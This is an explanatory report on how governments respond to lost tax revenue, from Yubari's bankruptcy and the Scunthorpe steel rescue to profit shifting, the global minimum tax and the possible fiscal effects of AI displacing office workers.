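Yubari had to repay ¥35.3 billion, eight times its annual budget, according to The Japan Times' *Long road to rehabilitation* (2007). That was about ¥2.7 million, or more than $22,000, for each resident. The recovery plan spread the repayment over 18 years under national government supervision. The town agreed to cut its staff from 269 to 103, raise taxes and fees, close its library and museum, and merge its schools, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Yubari launches revival planning* (2007). The cuts also hurt employment because the town hall had been the largest employer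 since the mines closed, Time noted.

Detroit got rid of about $7 billion of debt in its bankruptcy. Yubari got time and cheap refinancing, but it had to repay its debt. It expects to finish by March 2027, when two decades of staff pay cuts will end, according to *Bankruptcy-Induced Salary Cuts for Yubari City Workers to End*. Japan's national government protected its own budget and the principle that towns repay their debts, but it did little to restore Yubari's tax base. The town now has well under 10,000 residents.

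### Scunthorpe, 2025 and 2026

Britain's rescue of the Scunthorpe steelworks is unusual because the official advice on cost is public. The works belonged to British Steel, whose Chinese owner, Jingye, said in March 2025 that it was losing £700,000 a day. Jingye turned down a government offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces and began consulting on closure.

On 28 March officials told ministers that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe", according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). The officials saw no strong value-for-money case for stepping in and recommended helping the town cope with the job losses. Two weeks later ministers instead recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and it passed a law that day allowing the government to direct the company. The department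 had no budget for this and had to find savings elsewhere.

The government nationalised British Steel in July 2026. By 18 June it had provided £555 million, and the works was still costing £1.3 million a day, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). The daily cost comes to about £475 million a year, or £117,000 for each of the 4,052 permanent employees.

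How much revenue did this preserve? Someone earning £40,000 brings in about £13,000 a year in income tax and national insurance, counting the employer's share. If that person would otherwise draw £7,000 in benefits, each job is worth £20,000 to the government. The answer then depends on how many other jobs the works supports:

| Jobs that closure would end | Lost tax and extra benefits a year | Share of the subsidy |
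|---|---|---|
| 4,052, British Steel alone | £81 million | 17% |
| 10,000, the official upper estimate with suppliers | £200 million | 42% |
| 20,000, the local council leader's figure | £400 million | 84% |

Even the highest figure does not cover the subsidy, although the calculation assumes that nobody who lost a job would ever find another. It leaves out the cost of site cleanup and the taxes suppliers pay on their profits, which would narrow the gap, and the money British Steel will need for new furnaces, which would widen it.

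The council leader, Rob Waltham, made an argument similar to Andrew Glyn's about coal. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that the country could let the industry fail and spend years helping unemployed people, or "spend it now to invest effectively". Ministers hardly used this argument. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, told the Commons that "the ability to make steel remains a strategic national asset", according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). He also spoke of defence, railways, jobs and steel communities, and thanked the unions for helping to design the policy.

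The government's formal assessment of the 2025 law supports the same conclusion. It counted three kinds of benefit: steady supplies for construction projects, national resilience, and safety, according to RPC (2026), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog. It did not count tax revenue, although that would have strengthened its case. During the passage of the 2026 nationalisation law, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Fox proposed requiring ministers to consider the effect on "the public finances" before taking over a steel company (UK Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill Marshalled List of Amendments*).

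The best evidence on motive is probably a comparison with Port Talbot in Wales. Its owner, Tata Steel, employed many more people in Britain than British Steel did, so more tax revenue was at stake. The government gave Tata £500 million towards an electric furnace and let it close the blast furnaces there in 2024, with the loss of thousands of jobs. That left Scunthorpe with the last two in the country. A government protecting its tax base would have tried harder to save Port Talbot. Stepping in at Scunthorpe makes more sense if the aim was to keep the ability to make steel from iron ore.

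Votes may also have mattered. The emergency law came less than three weeks before local elections, and Reform UK, a right-wing party that had called for nationalisation, then won the new post of mayor of Greater Lincolnshire, which includes Scunthorpe.

### German car cities

German towns tax the profits of local businesses through the *Gewerbesteuer* and set the rate themselves, so a city with a large carmaker is rich in good years but very vulnerable when profits fall. Profits at Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Porsche have fallen steeply since 2023 because of weak sales in China, American tariffs and the cost of moving to electric cars. In Stuttgart, home to Mercedes-Benz and Porsche, business tax revenue roughly halved between 2023 and 2025.

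The national total does not show this. German towns collected a record €76.4 billion in trade tax in 2025, up 1.5%, according to *Gewerbesteuereinnahmen legen zu* (2026). Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Gewerbesteuer auf Rekordhoch* reports that the revenue then fell in the first half of 2026, and that town deficits are growing as social spending and interest costs rise.

Some places have chosen to replace lost revenue. Stuttgart and 27 other towns in its region raised their business tax rates, partly because they lacked money for roads, schools and nurseries, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gewerbesteuer*. Higher rates could bring in less than towns expect, according to *Höhere Gewerbesteuer könnte weniger einbringen als erwartet* (2026) from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. Taxpayers can also move to the next town, as in American cities.

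Germany evens out tax revenue between towns, so a city that loses business tax eventually receives more or pays in less. In Stuttgart's state, the calculation uses tax revenue from two years earlier. A city whose carmaker has just had a terrible year therefore still pays in according to its earlier, higher revenue.

Little of the money the federal government has offered is tied to the lost tax. In 2025 it set aside €100 billion over twelve years for state and local infrastructure, to make up for decades of low investment. It also agreed to cover what towns would lose from its own business tax cuts that year, accepting responsibility for a loss it had caused, as France did at Fessenheim. For the car industry, it promised €3 billion in grants to households that buy electric cars, citing the climate and the industry's future. Buyers can spend the grants on Chinese cars, which brings Stuttgart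 no business tax.

The state of Lower Saxony has a more direct way to protect jobs, because it holds 20% of the votes in Volkswagen. Together with the union representatives on the company's board, it can block plant closures. In December 2024 the company and the union agreed to cut 35,000 German jobs by 2030 without forced redundancies, and Volkswagen dropped its threat of immediate plant closures. Revenue was at stake, since the state gets a dividend from Volkswagen and towns such as Wolfsburg depend on the taxes it pays. But the deal protected the plants and current workers much better than the tax base, because governments will still lose the income tax on 35,000 jobs.

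## Did governments react differently when profits rather than jobs moved abroad?

Yes, governments have worked much harder to recover taxable profits than jobs, although it took them decades. They rewrote their tax rules several times to reach profits that companies record abroad, and said openly that they wanted the revenue. They passed few measures against moving jobs abroad, and supporters of those measures mostly talked about unemployment.

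When a bank moves a call centre from Ohio to India, the wages leave the country along with the taxes on them. Companies can also move profits abroad without moving jobs, laboratories or factories, which economists call profit shifting. For example, an American drug company can sell a patent to its own subsidiary in Bermuda and then pay the subsidiary for the right to use it. The payments lower the company's taxable profit in the US and raise its profit in Bermuda, which had no general tax on company profits until 2025.

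### Attempts to keep work at home

In 2004, Americans learned from news reports that some state helplines for people on food stamps were in India. State legislators were already working on the issue, and within a year they had introduced more than 100 bills against offshoring in almost 40 states, while at least five governors had taken action themselves (Schmit, *States try to keep jobs in the USA*, 2004). Congress barred contractors for one year from moving certain federal work abroad (Route Fifty, *New law will curb offshoring of federal IT work*, 2004).

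Most of the state bills never became law. Two years later, GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that only New Jersey and Arizona had banned offshoring in state contracts (*Offshoring in Six Human Services Programs*, 2006). California's legislature passed a ban, but the governor vetoed it, citing higher prices and trade agreements. NFAP, a policy research group, had warned that such bans could conflict with the Constitution and federal law.

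The states that acted cited unemployment, harm to the local economy and the privacy of personal data. Lost taxes may have been part of what they meant by harm to the economy, but North Carolina's costs suggest that taxes were not the main concern. Eight states moved call centres back to the US, and North Carolina paid an extra $1 million a year to run its own. If each worker there earned $25,000 and paid 7% of it in state taxes, the state would have needed about 570 workers to recover this, probably far more than a helpline employed. Nebraska, Utah and West Virginia considered the extra cost and left the work abroad.

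Democrats in Congress twice tried to pass the Bring Jobs Home Act, which would have given companies a tax credit for 20% of the cost of moving operations back to the US and stopped them from deducting the cost of moving operations abroad. The bill needed 60 votes to proceed in the Senate. It got 56 in 2012, according to LegiScan's *US SB3364* (2012), and 54 in 2014, according to ProPublica's *Bring Jobs Home Act* (2014). Only one Republican supported it in 2014, PolitiFact notes, and critics called it posturing because Democrats used the vote in attack ads.

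The critics had a point. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2012 that ending the deduction would raise about $168 million over ten years. About $17 million a year across the whole economy would hardly affect where companies build factories.

The HIRE Act, which Republican senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio proposed in September 2025, would have much more effect. According to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025), it would put a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers and stop companies from deducting those payments from their taxable profit. At today's 21% corporate tax rate, a $100 payment to an Indian software firm costs an American company $79 after tax, and it would cost $125 under the bill.

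Money raised by the HIRE Act would go into a fund for apprenticeships and retraining, so the bill aims to protect jobs and support displaced workers and would add little to the general budget. Bloomberg Government's *HIRE Act Would Make It Pricy to Be Competitive* (2025) argues that the bill amounts to a tariff on services and that companies could not quickly find trained Americans to do the work. An attempt to pass it by unanimous consent failed. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), went to the Senate Finance Committee in October 2025. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

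### The tax holiday of 2004

Congress did far more about profits than about jobs. Until 2018, the US taxed its companies' worldwide profits at 35%, but for most foreign profits the tax came due only when the company brought the money home, so many companies left it abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them deduct 85% of returned profits for one year, which cut the rate on those profits to 5.25% (15% of 35%).

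Companies brought back about $312 billion, according to *Repatriation Tax Holiday Hangover*, a report from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes. The report estimates that they avoided $3.3 billion in tax. That is far below the $109 billion that the full rate would have raised on that sum before credits for foreign taxes, probably because companies would otherwise have left most of the money abroad and paid nothing.

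Supporters had promised that the returned money would pay for investment and jobs, and the rules barred companies from spending it on buying back their own shares. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2009) found no increase in domestic investment, employment or research, even at companies that had lobbied for the tax holiday on those grounds. Each returned dollar was associated with almost a dollar more in payments to shareholders, an estimate that the final version of the paper lowered to between 60 and 92 cents. The rules failed because a company could use the returned dollars for wages it was going to pay anyway and give shareholders the cash this freed up.

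The holiday also led companies to wait for another one. When Congress considered a second holiday in 2011, JCT estimated that it would cost about $79 billion over ten years, partly because companies would keep more profit abroad in the hope of a third.

### Companies that moved their legal home

The 2004 law also penalized inversions, in which an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent to lower its tax bill. Several companies had recently done this in Bermuda, usually without moving their headquarters staff. Under the law, if the old shareholders own 80% or more of the new parent, the US still taxes it as an American company. If they own 60 to 80%, the company loses some tax advantages. Companies with substantial business in the new country are exempt.

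Companies got around this by merging with a smaller foreign firm that was still large enough to bring the old shareholders' stake below 80%. A new wave of these deals came in 2014. Senator Carl Levin's bill to tighten the rules would have lowered the threshold to 50%, but Congress did not pass it either. Accounting Today's *GOP Blocks Senate Bill Ending Deductibility of Moving Expenses* describes Levin's bill as broader than the jobs bill. JCT estimated that it would raise about $19.5 billion over ten years, more than a hundred times the yield from ending the deduction for moving jobs abroad.

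The Treasury then acted without Congress, issuing new rules in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Officials said that inversions were eroding the tax base. The 2016 rules ended the largest planned deal, a $160 billion merger between Pfizer and Allergan, a drug company that was legally Irish but had its main offices in New Jersey. Allergan had grown by buying American companies with its own shares, and the Treasury now ignored shares issued that way in the previous three years when it measured a foreign company's size. This made Allergan too small for the merger to bring the expected tax savings, and Pfizer dropped the deal two days after the Treasury issued the rules. A judge threw out the rule on shares in 2017 because the Treasury had skipped public consultation, and the Treasury reissued it the following year.

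None of this protected jobs directly, because an inversion mostly changes a company's legal address.

### The 2017 tax law

By 2017, American companies were holding more than $2 trillion of profits abroad. About $1 trillion of that was in cash and other liquid assets, according to the Tax Foundation. That year's tax law imposed a one-time tax of 15.5% on the liquid part and 8% on the rest, whether or not the company brought the money home. The Joint Committee on Taxation expected this to raise $339 billion over ten years. The companies had already earned the profits, so they could do little to avoid the tax.

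Congress also set a minimum tax on the foreign profits of American companies and stopped taxing most of the dividends their foreign subsidiaries send home. It cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, partly to make profit shifting less attractive. JCT estimated that the rate cut would cost about $1.35 trillion over the same ten years, four times what the government would collect on the old profits. Companies brought home more money in the first half of 2018 than in the previous three years combined, and economists at the Federal Reserve again found a large increase in share buybacks.

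### The global minimum tax

Other governments were losing tax revenue too. In 2013 the OECD began its Base Erosion and Profit Shifting project to counter these losses. The project led to 15 recommendations in 2015 and, in 2021, to a deal between more than 130 countries on a minimum tax of 15%. Between 2017 and 2020, more than a third of the profits of large multinationals, about $2.1 trillion a year, were taxed at less than 15%, according to World Commerce Review's *Low-taxed profit of MNEs*.

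The minimum tax covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. For each country where a group operates, it works out the tax the group pays there as a share of its profit. If the result is below 15%, the group owes:

top-up tax = (15% − its tax rate there) × (profit there − allowance)

The allowance is a percentage of the group's payroll, buildings and machinery in that country. The percentages are falling in stages to 5%. For example, two subsidiaries might each earn €100 million and pay 5% tax on it. The first is an office with almost no staff, so its allowance is close to zero and it owes €10 million. The second is a factory with a payroll of €200 million and machinery worth €400 million. Its allowance is €30 million, so it owes 10% of €70 million, or €7 million.

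A company that moves its factory abroad along with its profits therefore pays less tax than one that moves only its profits. This makes sense if the aim is to stop artificial profit shifting while letting countries compete for real investment. But it does nothing for workers whose factory has left, and it may slightly encourage companies to move factories abroad.

The OECD has changed its revenue estimates several times:

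| Published | What the figure covers | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Forecast | $150 billion |
| 2023 | Forecast | $220 billion |
| 2024 | Forecast | $155–192 billion |
| 2026 | Forecast, with an exemption for American companies | $91–155 billion |
| 2026 | Estimate of what the tax raised in 2024 | $90–124 billion |

The first two figures come from Business Standard, the third from the OECD's *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), the fourth from EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) and the last from Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. The last figure is the most informative because it uses companies' actual results. The OECD compared firms just above the €750 million threshold with firms just below it. The firms above it paid more tax, and there was little sign that they cut jobs or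 investment. The OECD (2026) also expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45% in time.

Michel (2026) is more critical in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He says the tax raised about a third of the 2023 forecast. That is right when revenue is measured as a share of all corporate tax, but in dollars the tax raised about half the forecast. He also argues that one year is too short to detect lost investment, which is fair, and that other research implies investment will eventually fall by about 8%.

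Much of the money also goes to the places that attracted the profits, because the country where a company records its profit has the first right to top up the tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. According to Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026), Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Countries that lost profits to them gain mostly if companies now have less reason to shift profits.

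### Digital services taxes

Some governments acted before there was a global deal. France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of large online platforms in 2019, and Britain followed in 2020 with a 2% tax on that of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. They taxed sales to local users because the companies recorded most of their profits elsewhere. The British tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, less than 0.1% of government revenue.

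Most of the companies paying these taxes were American, and the US government threatened tariffs in response. Canada scrapped its version in June 2025, the night before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The OECD had hoped to replace the national taxes with a second agreement, which would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where those companies have customers. International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD* put the profits involved at about $200 billion and the tax on them at $13 to $36 billion a year. The plan could not work without the US, which never ratified it. In October 2026 the countries involved asked the OECD for a new plan, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

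### Why profits are easier to recover

When a company shifts its profits abroad, a government can often tax them by changing a rule, because the company still has the money. A closed factory earns nothing to tax, and the government can get it reopened only by making that worthwhile for the owner.

Suppose an American company has a factory with 1,000 workers who earn $50,000 each, and would save $20 million a year by moving production abroad. At the 24% tax rate used earlier for such workers, the federal government could lose $12 million a year. To keep the factory, the government might have to pay the company up to $20 million a year.

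The treasury may not lose much from the move either. If the company reports the extra $20 million as profit in the US, it owes $7 million in tax at the pre-2018 rate of 35%. The workers would then have to earn only about 42% of their old pay elsewhere for the treasury to break even, leaving aside benefits. At today's 21% rate, they would need to earn 65%. But if the company records the extra profit in Bermuda, the treasury loses the $7 million as well. A finance ministry can therefore tolerate factories moving abroad as long as it can still tax the owners' profits, even though the workers and their town still lose out.

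The federal government collects most American corporate tax and writes the rules on foreign profits, so it can respond when it loses revenue. Campbell, Ohio, lacked that power when its mill closed.

### Decades of delay

Even so, governments tolerated profit shifting for a long time. The economist Kimberly Clausing estimated that it cost the US between $77 billion and $111 billion in 2012, or 3 to 4.5% of federal receipts. That is at least twice the China shock's estimated cost to the Treasury. Michel thinks older estimates were too high and that profit shifting has since declined. But officials knew the loss was large, so they could not plead ignorance as they could with Chinese imports.

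The Treasury even made the problem worse with rules that took effect in 1997. They let companies choose how the US would classify many of their foreign subsidiaries, which made it easy to move profits between them without paying American tax. Treasury officials noticed within about a year and tried to restrict the practice, but gave up after companies and members of Congress objected. In 2009 President Obama proposed closing the loophole, which the Treasury estimated would raise about $87 billion over ten years, but his administration dropped the idea within a year.

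The OECD published a report on harmful tax competition in 1998, but in 2001 the Bush administration withdrew its support for much of the resulting campaign. Governments made progress after the 2008 financial crisis, when large deficits and public anger at companies such as Starbucks and Google made the issue harder to ignore. The minimum tax started in 2024, 26 years after the first report.

Companies argued that higher taxes at home would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Milin, in *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?*, calls this a myth and notes that the US taxes its corporations less than similar countries do. Right or not, the argument helped persuade several administrations to accept revenue losses they could have reduced.

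The US then won an exemption for American companies from key parts of the global minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to American companies. The other G7 countries agreed to the exemption, and Congress dropped the threat, according to Michel's *What OBBBA Means for the OECD Global Minimum Tax*. In January 2026, 147 countries accepted the arrangement, according to TaxProf Blog's *OECD Press Release and Webinar* (2026). Other countries can no longer top up the tax on profits that American groups record in third countries. They can still top up the tax on profits recorded within their own borders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*.

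Washington also had revenue reasons for this. JCT had estimated that the US would lose $122 billion between 2023 and 2033 if the rest of the world adopted the tax and the US did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the G7 deal would prevent the loss of more than $100 billion.

Michel argues that the exemption costs other countries little, since the US already taxes its companies' foreign profits. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the exemption a flawed compromise but better than losing the minimum tax altogether. An important weakness of the American tax is that it lets a company average the tax on its foreign profits across countries, so profits taxed at 25% in Germany can offset profits taxed at almost nothing in a tax haven.

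## Would AI threaten tax revenue in a way that factory closures did not?

It could, because AI may displace office workers, who pay much more tax than factory workers did, and may also take over the kinds of service jobs that made up for lost factory work. If that happened on a large scale, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits) would fall much further than it did during deindustrialization. But in late 2026 AI's effect on jobs was still hard to detect, and the AI boom was raising tax revenue, most visibly in California.

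### AI's effect on jobs so far

The American economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies are hiring less rather than laying people off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

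Other evidence suggests a smaller effect:

- Two economists at UCLA looked at recent college graduates, the group that many people expected AI to hurt first. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other workers. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made no difference.
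- The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
- The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

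If AI had eliminated 1.5 million jobs, more graduates should have been unemployed, unless they took other work, as some probably did. A graduate who becomes a barista instead of an analyst pays less tax but isn't counted as unemployed.

Even on the worst reading, the cost to the federal government is still small. A single worker on $100,000 brings in about $28,500 a year in federal income and payroll tax, counting the employer's half. Suppose AI caused the whole gap, every missing job would have paid $100,000, and nobody found other work:

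1.5 million × $28,500 ≈ $43 billion a year

That is 0.8% of federal receipts in fiscal 2026, a smaller share than the China shock cost.

### How larger job losses would compare with factory closures

AI puts at least as large a share of jobs at risk as factory closures did. The 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count are about a fifth of American payroll jobs, roughly manufacturing's share when its employment peaked in 1979. A broader count that includes all managers and professionals is about 70 million people, more than 40% of workers.

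Pay is a bigger difference. A worker on $100,000 brings in two and a half times as much federal tax as one on $50,000. IRS data for 2022 show that the top 10% of taxpayers, with incomes above about $179,000, paid 72% of federal income tax, while the bottom half paid 3%. California depends even more on its top earners. The top 1% typically pay 40 to 50% of the state's income tax, according to *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget* (Winegarden, 2026), written for a free-market think tank. Some of this money comes from investments, which AI might make more valuable, so not all of it is at risk. But the research organisation RAND expects the loss of high-paid office jobs to hurt federal revenue disproportionately (Price and Suresh, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, 2026).

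The third difference is speed. Factories lost about 580,000 jobs a year between 2000 and 2010, while white-collar employment has been shrinking by about 200,000 a year. It could shrink much faster. AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs within four years, according to scenarios from Anthropic that Jassem (2026) describes in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. On the narrow count, and again assuming that nobody finds other work, the federal government would lose:

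31.9 million × 20% × $28,500 ≈ $182 billion a year

The loss would be about 3.4% of receipts, against 1.4% for the China shock. It would arrive over four years instead of twelve, so it would build up about seven times as fast. On the broad count it would be more than 7% of receipts. Extra tax on company profits would offset some of this, but Price and Suresh, who simulated AI displacing 10% of the workforce, expect a shock as large as a recession even if the displaced workers find jobs with similar pay.

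More of the loss would also fall on national governments. When a mill closed, the loss hit the budget of a town like Campbell, Ohio, which depended on taxes from one company's property. Office workers mostly live around large cities with many employers, and they pay mainly income and payroll taxes. If they lost their jobs, the national treasury and states with steep income taxes, such as California and New York, would notice first. The forecast that governments will intervene therefore fits AI better than it fits factory closures, because the government that loses the money would also have the power to respond.

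The last comparison is the hardest because it depends on jobs that do not exist yet. In the late twentieth century, new service jobs almost exactly replaced the farm and factory jobs that rich countries lost. AI threatens many of those same services, including accounting, customer support and software. Employment is still growing outside those services, with 4.4 million jobs added since 2023. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as in the past. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants the government to help by using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sweden did something similar when it lost its factories, but a government needs revenue from elsewhere to pay for such jobs.

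### Why wages can support only so much tax

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out in three steps what happens to taxes on wages as the labour share falls.

A tax on wages collects a share of national income equal to the tax rate times the labour share. If wages are 57% of national income, a 30% tax on them collects 17% of national income. If wages fall to 20% of national income, the same tax rate collects 6%.

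Second, a government can raise the rate, but only up to a point. People work less when they keep less of their pay, so there is a rate at which revenue peaks. Korinek and Lockwood describe the response with a number, ε. If ε is 0.5, cutting take-home pay by 10% reduces work by about 5%. The results are:

best rate for revenue = 1 ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

maximum revenue ÷ national income = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

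Third, the labour share goes to zero. The best rate rises toward 100%, but 100% of almost nothing is almost nothing. The table uses an ε of 0.5:

| Labour share | Rate that raises most revenue | Maximum revenue as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 78% | 44% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

Federal, state and local taxes in the United States total about a quarter of national income. With an ε of 0.5, taxes on wages alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%. In practice, they would fall short at a much higher labour share, because no democracy is likely to take 87% of people's pay.

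The ceiling applies to revenue as a share of income, not in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that if AI makes the economy much larger, total wages could rise even as their share falls. They think governments would still want other revenue sources, because a falling wage share means greater inequality.

They mainly propose taxing consumption. A constant tax rate on everything people buy falls on spending from wages, profits and old savings, and it doesn't discourage saving because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. They calculate that replacing all American taxes this way would take a rate of about 37.5%. They would also tax economic rents, meaning income beyond what someone needs to make an activity worthwhile, such as monopoly profits and the value of unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets.

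Token taxes fit this plan if they apply only to the final customer. A person chatting with an AI model at home would pay, but a factory using the same model to plan deliveries would not. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing power or robots in the near term because those would discourage investment. In a distant future where AI systems own most of the capital and keep reinvesting the proceeds, there would be little human spending to tax, so they suggest taxing the systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model. In a Brookings article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek discloses an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic.

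Countries that already have a value added tax could make the first change fairly easily, much as rich countries once replaced their tariffs, but the United States would have to create one.

People who lose their wages also spend less, which reduces revenue from a consumption tax. The model mostly avoids this problem by assuming that everyone receives an equal sum from the proceeds. Owners of AI companies pay the tax only when they spend their gains, and only in the country where they spend them.

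### How far would the labour share have to fall?

ITIF's model is much more reassuring. It starts from 2023, when the labour share was 57% and the federal government took about 17% of wages in tax. In the model, revenue is about $4.7 trillion that year and rises to $4.9 trillion the next, as the economy grows at its average rate for the previous two decades, about 4.5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The labour share would have to drop to about 52% in that one year of growth to push revenue back below $4.7 trillion. To keep revenue there for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. ITIF considers this close to implausible, because the labour share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

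The arithmetic is right, but the yardstick is the previous year's revenue in dollars. Five points of labour share is roughly what it takes to cancel one year of growth, and part of that growth is only inflation. Measured against GDP, the same fall looks different:

5 points × 17% = 0.85 points of GDP

0.85 ÷ 17 = 5% of revenue

The last step works because federal revenue is also about 17% of GDP. In ITIF's model, this loss appears as flat revenue, but the loss is more than three times the China shock's estimated cost to the Treasury.

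GDP is the better yardstick because public spending tends to grow with the economy. Soldiers, teachers and nurses expect their pay to keep up with everyone else's. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner point out in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* that spending on many American benefit programs, and the spending Congress sets each year, have shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades or more. By the end of ITIF's ten-year case, revenue would have fallen by about 6 percentage points as a share of GDP, a drop of more than a third, but the government would still be collecting as many dollars as at the start.

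ITIF's model also overstates the loss in one way, because it subtracts the tax on lost wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government taxes capital income at a rate more than 40% lower than income in general. If the government collected 10% instead of 17% on those five points of GDP, it would lose 0.35 points of GDP, or 2% of its revenue. It would lose the full 5% only if the profits were untaxed.

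History supports ITIF on the pace of change. The American labour share has mostly moved between 57% and 64% since the 1950s, and federal revenue held steady relative to GDP throughout. Congress could probably cope with a five-point fall in the labour share over twenty years. The same fall over three or four years would be much harder to manage, and the past is a poor guide to whether AI could cause one that fast.

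### Countries without AI companies

When a firm replaces a worker with foreign AI software, part of the money that went to the worker's pay goes to the AI company abroad. Ieong and colleagues, writing for the Windfall Trust, a group concerned with sharing the gains from AI, warn that the government of the worker's country may entirely lose the right to tax that money.

Take a British accountant on £50,000. The government collects about £17,200 a year in income tax and national insurance, including the employer's share. Suppose the firm replaces the accountant with a foreign AI service, keeps the savings as profit and pays corporation tax at 25%:

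| Price of the AI service | Firm's extra profit | Corporation tax on it | Tax lost | Share of the original tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £46,750 | £11,700 | £5,500 | 32% |
| £50,000 | £6,750 | £1,700 | £15,500 | 90% |

The loss depends mostly on how much the AI company can charge. If a few companies dominate the market and set high prices, the tax base moves to wherever they record their profits. If AI is cheap, the British firm keeps the gain, unless its rivals buy the same service and competition forces them all to cut prices. Customers would then benefit, but the government would collect little from the AI company or the British firm. Price and Suresh warn that very cheap AI could reduce corporate tax revenue and even cause prices to fall across the economy, which would shrink tax receipts in dollars while debts stayed the same.

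The British government has some ways to recover the money. Households pay VAT on AI subscriptions they buy from abroad, but businesses can usually reclaim theirs. A tax on digital services can cover some companies' sales. Taxing profits is harder, especially since American companies won an exemption from parts of the global minimum tax. The largest digital companies already pay a tax rate well below the rich-country average of 20.2%, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

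Economists disagree about whether one country can raise taxes on capital by itself. Spencer Bastani told Transformer that doing so would take global coordination, because capital would otherwise move to countries with lower taxes. Bret Bogenschneider, another tax scholar, replied that high-tax countries already have plenty of capital and economic activity, and low-tax countries have little. If Bastani is right, coordination would probably be slow, since governments agreed on the global minimum tax eight years after the OECD began the project that led to it.

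Economists also disagree about whether tax systems favour machines over people. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the US taxes labour at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. But Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, points out that employers can deduct a whole wage in the year they pay it, so letting them do the same for a computer gives it no special advantage. That is a fair point about the employer's choice, but the worker pays tax on the wage and the computer doesn't, so the treasury can still lose money when a computer replaces a worker.

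Ieong and colleagues expect some countries' tax systems to be fairly resilient to AI, depending on what the country taxes, how old its population is, and whether AI makes its exports more or less valuable.

### The AI boom has raised revenue

The tax base has been growing where the AI companies are. Technology shares have risen by more than 150% since late 2022, and California's income tax collections grew at twice their historical pace in the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on its budget.

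Much of the money comes from engineers and managers who are paid partly in shares, which California taxes as income. Stock pay at ten large technology companies now generates about $14 billion a year in withheld income tax, about 13% of the state's total, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in November 2026, brought the state about another $1 billion.

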